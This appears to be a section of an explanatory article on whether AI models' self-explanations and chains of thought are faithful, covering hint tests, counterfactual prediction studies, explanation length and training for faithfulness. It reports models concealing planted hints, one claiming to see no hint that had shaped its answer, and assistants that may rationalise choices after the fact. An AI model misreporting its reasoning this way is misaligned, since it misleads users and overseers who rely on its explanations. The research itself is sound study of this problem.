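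Anthropic's 2025 study of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, also found that the models sometimes used hints without mentioning them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which a reasoning model wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although a hint had demonstrably affected its answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than earlier models do, but warns that this does not make them highly faithful. It tested only one planted cue at a time, and a real decision may have many influences.

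Where the user looks also matters. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted how often models acknowledged a hint in their chain of thought and in the answer that followed. The gap was extreme for three of them:

| Model | Hint acknowledged in the reasoning | Hint acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

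The counts are approximate because they come from keyword matching, but someone who read only these models' answers would almost never learn about the hint. Most guidelines would recommend showing a lay user a shorter, tidier answer.

It can be hard to judge whether a text acknowledges a hint. In the same study, one automatic classifier rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful and another 82.6%. They disagreed most about hints that tested sycophancy, the tendency to go along with someone's opinion. Models in every family acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

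Some researchers reject the test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* summarises a related objection, that a missing hint may mean only that the model had too little room to write everything down. The explanation would then not misrepresent the model's reasons, but it would still not help an applicant whose postcode decided the case and was left out.

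### Do self-explanations help predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to hint tests on other grounds. Newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves the tests less to measure, and a test designed to find failures cannot show how much an explanation gets right. Their alternative is a form of counterfactual simulation with language models as the observers:

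1. A model reads a description, for example of a patient, answers a yes-or-no question about it and explains the answer.
2. The researchers pick another real case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features.
3. An observer predicts the model's answer to the new case, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. The model answers the new case, which shows whether the observer was right.

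The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An observer who improves from 80% to 86% has gained 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The subjects included heart disease, staff turnover, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations raised the average accuracy of five observers, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points (a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%).

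Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer:

| Family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

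In every model family, models explained themselves better than outside models did, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the outside models' explanations achieved 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of what an observer learned was available to another model that had seen only the question and the answer.

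In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The smallest models did worst. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The gain ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. When the models predicted income, explanations were more likely to mislead if the new case differed in education or occupation, while sex, race and age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated criteria into words, rather than hiding a social bias.

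The observers were language models, and people may get less from the same text. In an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, summarised by Agarwal and colleagues, self-explanations led people to form inaccurate mental models. The main experiment covered only yes-or-no decisions and gave models no clear reason to conceal anything. Its result is an average, and Mayne and colleagues say that may not be enough where a single failure would be serious.

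In their smaller analysis of one model, Olmo 3, faithfulness appeared to increase during post-training, the stage in which developers usually apply RLHF. Post-training includes other kinds of training too, so training on human preferences could still have reduced faithfulness, but the result gives no sign of a large reduction.

An explanation can improve predictions of a model's decisions and still leave out something that could decide the case, so the results of hint tests and prediction tests can both be correct for the same explanation. Suppose a language model follows the lender's formula exactly and explains the refusal by the missed payment and the debts. An observer would rightly expect approval for the same applicant without the missed payment. But the observer would wrongly expect a refusal if the applicant had the missed payment and lived in a group A postcode, because the explanation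 doesn't mention postcode. The score would then be 46, which is enough for approval.

### Longer explanations and larger models

A longer explanation is less likely to leave something out, and Siegel and colleagues examined how this affects faithfulness scores. They inserted a random word into a question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its new explanation mentioned the word. In one example, a man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building. A model initially gave 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left open whether the man was outdoors. After the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave 93.8% probability to the answer that he was outdoors, but its explanation did not mention the word.

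The simplest score is the share of influential words that the explanation mentions. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time, so researchers have also used the correlation between a word's influence and its mention. But correlation favours short explanations when influential words are rare. On one of the three datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a large model. The invented figures below use that rate, with 1,000 inserted words:

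| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Other words mentioned | 50 of 986 | 300 of 986 |
| Correlation | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Difference between the two shares | 45 points | 55 points |

The long explanations miss far fewer of the words that mattered, but they score lower on correlation because they also mention many words that did not. Ranking by the difference between the two shares reverses the order. Neither measure shows which text is better for a reader. An auditor might accept 300 irrelevant words to find five more that mattered, but an applicant might stop reading.

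Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed a score that combines a model's results across several requested lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". A model scores higher if it can mention what mattered and omit the rest. They compared 75 models from 13 families and found that larger models within each family gave more faithful explanations, and that faithfulness rose with accuracy on the task. Mayne and colleagues found the same trend in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among proprietary models.

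The encouraging results may be partly due to the tasks, which were common-sense questions. On such questions, an accurate model's explanations can probably be both plausible and faithful. Siegel and colleagues warn that scores on these tasks could overestimate faithfulness if models mainly leave out reasons that people would disapprove of. In lending decisions, those reasons would include the applicant's postcode.

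### Training models to reason more faithfully

If training on human preferences rewards plausibility, developers could try to reward faithfulness instead. They would first have to choose a way of measuring it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, looked at how much depends on this choice. They used six tests:

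| Test | What researchers do | Result if the reasoning is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | The model becomes less sure of its answer |
| Filler | Replace the reasoning with meaningless symbols | The model becomes less sure of its answer |
| Added mistake | Put an error in one step and let the model continue | The model becomes less sure of its answer |
| Paraphrase | Reword the first part and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
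| Attribution match | Compare the input words behind the reasoning with those behind the answer | The same words matter for both |
| Unlearning | Make the model forget the knowledge used in a step | The answer changes |

For the refused applicant, a mistake added to the model's written steps might be "The applicant has missed no payments". If the model's answer depended on those steps, it should shift towards approval.

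The researchers had three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters write several chains of thought for each science or logic question. They used one test of faithfulness to pick the most and least faithful chains. They then trained each model either to imitate the most faithful chain or to prefer it to the least faithful one, and scored the trained model on that test and the others.

| Trained on | Scored on | Settings that improved |
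|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Tests of the text | 47 of 55 |
| A test of the text | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Early answering, filler, mistake or paraphrase | Another of these four | 96 of 144 |

Sun and colleagues recommend unlearning as the more dependable training target. Training on it led to improvements only slightly more often than training on the text tests (85% against 83%), but the gains from the text tests varied more in size. On the science questions, training on filler raised the unlearning score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.040, while training on added mistakes raised it by only 0.010. Even training directly on unlearning raised the score by only about 0.05.

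The four tests that alter the reasoning agreed least with one another. In a third of the settings, training on one did not improve another. One likely reason is that a model scores well on the paraphrase test if it keeps its answer when the text changes, but scores well on the mistake test if its answer shifts. A developer who reported only the test used in training could claim more faithful reasoning while results on another test got worse.

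*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the 2026 doctoral thesis by Jingyi Sun that includes this work, warns about the recommended target because later research found that making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled text can also change its score substantially. Some of the effect may therefore come from damage to the model. The thesis also reports that training on unlearning changed the visible text less than training on the other tests did, so readers would have trouble noticing the improvement and user ratings could easily miss it.

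Two other experiments in the thesis tested ways to improve explanations without making them harder to read. The first method identified the input words that mattered to a model's prediction and trained the model to use them as cues when explaining itself. The explanations became more faithful than those from ordinary training, and people rated them slightly higher.

The second was on fact-checking, where a model had to explain why it was unsure by pointing to agreements and conflicts between a claim and the evidence. One version listed these passages in the prompt, and the other directed the model's attention to them as it wrote. Directing attention produced more faithful explanations, but people found the explanations from the version that listed the passages more helpful. The thesis suggests that the extracted passages were fragments and lacked context that readers wanted. Both versions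 produced more faithful explanations than ordinary prompting.

### Explanation as conversation

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that researchers should evaluate an explanation as a whole exchange, including its timing, its tone and what the two sides said before. They call this approach human-centred conversational XAI. Their paper is a proposal with three scenarios adapted from earlier research, and it has no new user data.

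In two scenarios, an explanation would pass a faithfulness test but fail to help the person who receives it. In the first, a health app flags a problem to Margaret, who is 72. When she asks why, it lists her blood pressure readings, fatigue scores and a medication adherence score of 61%. The answer is accurate, but she finds it confusing and does not mention it to her doctor. In the second, a tutoring system gives a student the same correct explanation of an algebra problem three times. The student has misunderstood which term to isolate first, and a human tutor would have noticed and tried something else.

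The remaining scenario shows the opposite risk. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned a child and said he liked the outdoors. This satisfies him, but the assistant may have picked the destination for other reasons and then searched the conversation for something that fitted. Mathur and Desai point out that David cannot tell whether this happened, and that the fluent, personal answer may lead him to trust it too much. The more of the conversation a model can draw on, the more easily it can write an explanation that suits the listener.

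They leave open whether a warm or an authoritative tone changes what people understand, how far they trust an explanation, and whether they challenge it. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same facts in different tones, include some false explanations, and measure which ones people believe. A user study in Sun's thesis varied the content of explanations instead. Participants judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could open two passages of evidence for each claim. Explanations of the verdict and explanations of the system's uncertainty did not differ significantly in how useful participants found them. Most participants did not rely on the explanation alone, and 64% opened both passages for every claim.

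A conversational system could also check some of its own claims before making them. The travel assistant could generate the recommendation again with the child left out and check whether the destination changes. *How good is my story?* describes TalkToModel, which lets users ask a language model questions about a model, using SHAP and LIME underneath. The lender could go further, because it has the formula. When an applicant asks whether the postcode mattered, the system could recalculate the score with a group A postcode and use the language model only to word the reply: "Yes. With a postcode in group A, you would have scored 46 and we would have approved the loan."
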